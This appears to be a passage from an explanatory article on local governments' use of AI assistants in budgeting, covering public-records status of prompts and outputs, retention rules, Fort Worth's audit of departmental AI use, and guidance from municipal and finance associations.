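Whether AI prompts and outputs are public records depends on the state. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that in North Carolina both are public records when employees use AI for their work, even on personal accounts, though exceptions can apply. San José's AI policy warns that both may be subject to public records laws, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Generative AI and Health Departments* (2025).

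In February 2026, by contrast, Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records largely sided with agencies that had withheld chat logs as personal working papers and internal deliberations. The California Special Districts Association's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) still lists as an open question whether agencies in the state must keep employees' prompts. Federal agencies don't automatically create a record by using AI, according to Graham's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

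One argument for keeping some sessions private is that an official who expects every prompt to appear in the newspaper may stop asking an assistant to find the weaknesses in a plan, which is one of its best uses. But logs can also show what readers can't learn from the finished document. The UNC School of Government describes an employee of a Washington city who asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would exclude one software vendor "without explicitly saying so", and then for requirements that would favor another. Some of ChatGPT's wording appeared in the city's final request for proposals, and the favored vendor won the $2.7 million contract.

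A city should keep the AI sessions that shaped its budget, whether or not it has to release them. The Florida League of Cities divides AI records into three groups. Staff can delete passing queries when they no longer need them, and working drafts once the final version is out. They must keep outputs that informed a decision, such as a "budget choice," for as long as the records of the decision itself.

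A budget session can fit both of the last two groups. If staff treat a request to close the budget gap as a working draft, they can delete it when the council adopts the budget, which is when residents may start asking who decided to close the pool. It is safer to classify a session as decision support whenever the assistant proposed an amount or ranked options. The city also needs to check its supplier's settings, because a system that deletes chats after 30 days would lose most of a budget season's chats before the final vote.

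The league recommends logging the tool, date, department and purpose, along with the document that used the output, the person who approved it and any sensitive data involved. For budgets, a city should also record who set the priority, since the person who approves a draft may not have chosen the cuts.

### Audits and professional guidance

Fort Worth's audit shows what a city can learn by checking how its departments use AI. Of the 27 departments that auditors surveyed, 18 used AI tools, five said they didn't and four never replied. The auditors found that employees in the departments they sampled reviewed AI output for accuracy and told their supervisors which systems they had used. They found no breaches of city policy, but concluded that AI use can be hard to track because AI's work is sometimes difficult to tell from an employee's.

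The audit relied mostly on surveys, interviews and demonstrations, and reports no error rate or test for slant. Employees who know an auditor is watching will probably check their work. The city's updated policy no longer requires employees to notify a supervisor when they use AI built into an approved product, such as a word processor. That makes sense for everyday writing, but an assistant's suggestions could end up in a budget request without anyone recording them.

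National guidance is still general. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026) lists accuracy, privacy, cybersecurity, transparency and public trust as risks. The Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), the main professional body for American public finance staff, doesn't appear to have published a formal standard for using AI in budgets. A 2025 GFOA conference session, *Ready or Not*, covered suppliers and risks, and slides from Boulder County (2025) report that GFOA is concerned about over-reliance on AI.

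The Florida League of Cities advises that budget priorities should remain "the responsibility of elected officials and finance staff". That is a sound limit on AI, but finance staff can only propose priorities for elected officials to adopt.

ICMA, an association of city and county managers, advises governments to track error rates and to change or drop systems that don't deliver results. A budget office could start by listing every mistake its reviewers find and every choice that nobody was assigned to make. If most of the mistakes are outdated fees, staff can give the assistant the current fee schedule next year. If the drafts keep cutting the same department's funding without anyone having decided to, staff will have found a bias that no published test would have caught.
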